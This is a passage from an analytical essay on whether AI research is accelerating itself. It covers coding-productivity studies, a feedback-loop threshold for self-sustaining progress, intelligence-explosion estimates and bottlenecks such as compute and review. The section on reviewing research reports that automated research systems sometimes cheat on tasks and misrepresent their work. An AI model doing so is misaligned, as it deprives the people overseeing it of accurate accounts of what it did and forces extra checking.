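People can badly misjudge such gains. In a randomised trial METR ran in 2025, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer when they used the AI tools of the time, but believed the tools had made them about 20 per cent faster. Today's tools are far better, so the slowdown is out of date, but the trial still shows why a four-fold improvement reported in a staff survey needs independent confirmation.

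The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). By Amdahl's law, a 2.8-fold increase in coding speed would produce a 1.3-fold increase in releases if writing code took up about 36 per cent of the work, with planning, testing and review making up the rest. Downloads did not rise to match releases, possibly because users have limited time for new software.

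Research is harder to judge than software. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 unpublished research questions from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected the results in both case studies. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had a similar result. Two cases are a small sample, but they show an unusually clear difference between programming and research.

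Chan and colleagues describe an automated system that generated ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading conference. Workshop standards are usually lower than those of the conference itself. Other systems have solved a problem in AI safety research better than human experts. But GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

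### The strength of the feedback

These results matter for the indirect argument only if better AI speeds up the research that produces still better AI. Cunningham and colleagues break the process into three links. More research effort improves the algorithms, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI adds to research effort. Each link has a strength, which is the percentage increase in one quantity that results from a 1 per cent increase in the one before. Progress accelerates without additional people or computers if

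(effort → algorithms) × (algorithms → capability) × (capability → effort) > 1

They put the first strength at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both been roughly tripling every year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. By their estimate of the second strength, doubling the efficiency of the algorithms adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. For progress to accelerate by itself, those 4.5 points must at least double research effort, which requires each point to add about 15 per cent.

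There is almost no direct evidence of how much each point adds. Cunningham and colleagues use the four-fold improvement reported at Anthropic, which they think is very likely too high. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when it was still doubtful that AI benefited programmers. A four-fold gain over 16 points works out to about 9 per cent per point. Research effort would have had to rise roughly ten-fold over those 16 points to meet the threshold.

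This conclusion is tentative because the first strength is also uncertain. Chan and colleagues cite estimates of between 1.2 and 1.9 for it in three areas of AI research. At 1.9, the threshold falls from 15 per cent a point to about 8, and the four-fold figure would exceed it. A two-fold improvement, at the top of METR's survey, would amount to 4 per cent a point, still well below the threshold. Any conclusion about whether AI research is already accelerating itself therefore depends on a survey of staff at one company and on an uncertain estimate of the first strength.

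The effect of each point is probably also growing. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They conclude that a self-sustaining acceleration has not begun but could begin soon. Chan and colleagues, who include employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, also think that AI has not reached the threshold but is getting closer to it.

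Full automation would make the feedback much stronger. Chan and colleagues calculate that if the estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 still held and nothing else got in the way, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, are more cautious about total progress. They give a probability of about 60 per cent that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of progress at today's pace into less than one year, and about 20 per cent that it would compress more than ten.

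### Do the bottlenecks stay?

The evidence from 2026 fits two expectations. One is that programming now takes little effort, but the need for judgement, review and computing power will keep holding research back. The other is that these limits will be overcome in turn, as the programming limit was. Genewein and colleagues point out that any cognitive task that still needs people becomes an economic bottleneck, which increases the pressure to automate it. That pressure does not guarantee success, but a company that has automated most of its research has a strong reason to work on the rest.

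Human researchers already seem to be losing their advantage in judgement. Anthropic compared its researchers' decisions about what to do next in AI research with Claude's. Cunningham and colleagues report that Claude models released in 2025 made the better choice 50 per cent of the time, and that Claude Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of the time in April 2026. The result is self-reported, and choosing the next step in an existing project is easier than choosing the project. Still, it gives little reason to think that judgement will remain a human speciality.

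Reviewing research is harder to hand over to AI systems. Chan and colleagues report that these systems sometimes cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work, so more automated research may need more checking. Copies of the same model are also likely to miss the same errors. AI research has an advantage here because many improvements are easy to measure, such as faster training. But new research directions lack a clear measure, and it may take months to find out whether one was a good idea.

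Computing power is the bottleneck most likely to last, since better programming does not build chip factories. Long training runs can take three months or more. Developers can shorten the wait by repeatedly improving an already trained model, though nobody knows how far this can go. Some algorithms may help only on larger computers. If most improvements are of this kind, a brilliant programmer with a fixed supply of computers would soon run out of useful improvements to make. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a more hopeful explanation: researchers looked for algorithms suited to large computers because their computers kept getting larger. Researchers who did not expect larger computers might find algorithms that work without them.

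Even a lasting shortage of computing power would not stop progress. If the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power is 0.5, research with unlimited labour grows as fast as computing power, and the world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. Better AI also earns more money, which pays for more chips. Progress would be rapid, but its pace would depend on how fast data centres are built rather than on programming skill.

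Faster AI research also might not produce a superintelligence. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from the broad ones that the rest of the economy needs. The condition for self-sustaining acceleration includes only the narrow ones. AI could therefore keep getting better at making AI research more efficient while hardly improving at other work. Chalmers's first premise would then be true and his second false.

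The acceleration might also be short. Suppose a system needs two processes, and AI can reduce the computation required for only one of them. Even if that process came to require none, the total could not fall below what the other requires. An algorithm already at 50 per cent of its maximum efficiency can at most become twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call such short accelerations "growth spurts" and expect them first in work that is easy to check, such as making models run faster.

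Under the weakened version of Chalmers's second premise, a narrow system need not acquire broad abilities itself if it can discover a method that lets another system learn them. Cunningham and colleagues mention algorithms that learn from very few examples and keep updating their weights during use, which would supply the long-term learning that current models lack. An AI researcher could test such a method quickly on problems in mathematics or programming, where a computer can check the answers. Testing whether it also works in biology or diplomacy would take much longer, because the results depend on how cells and people respond.
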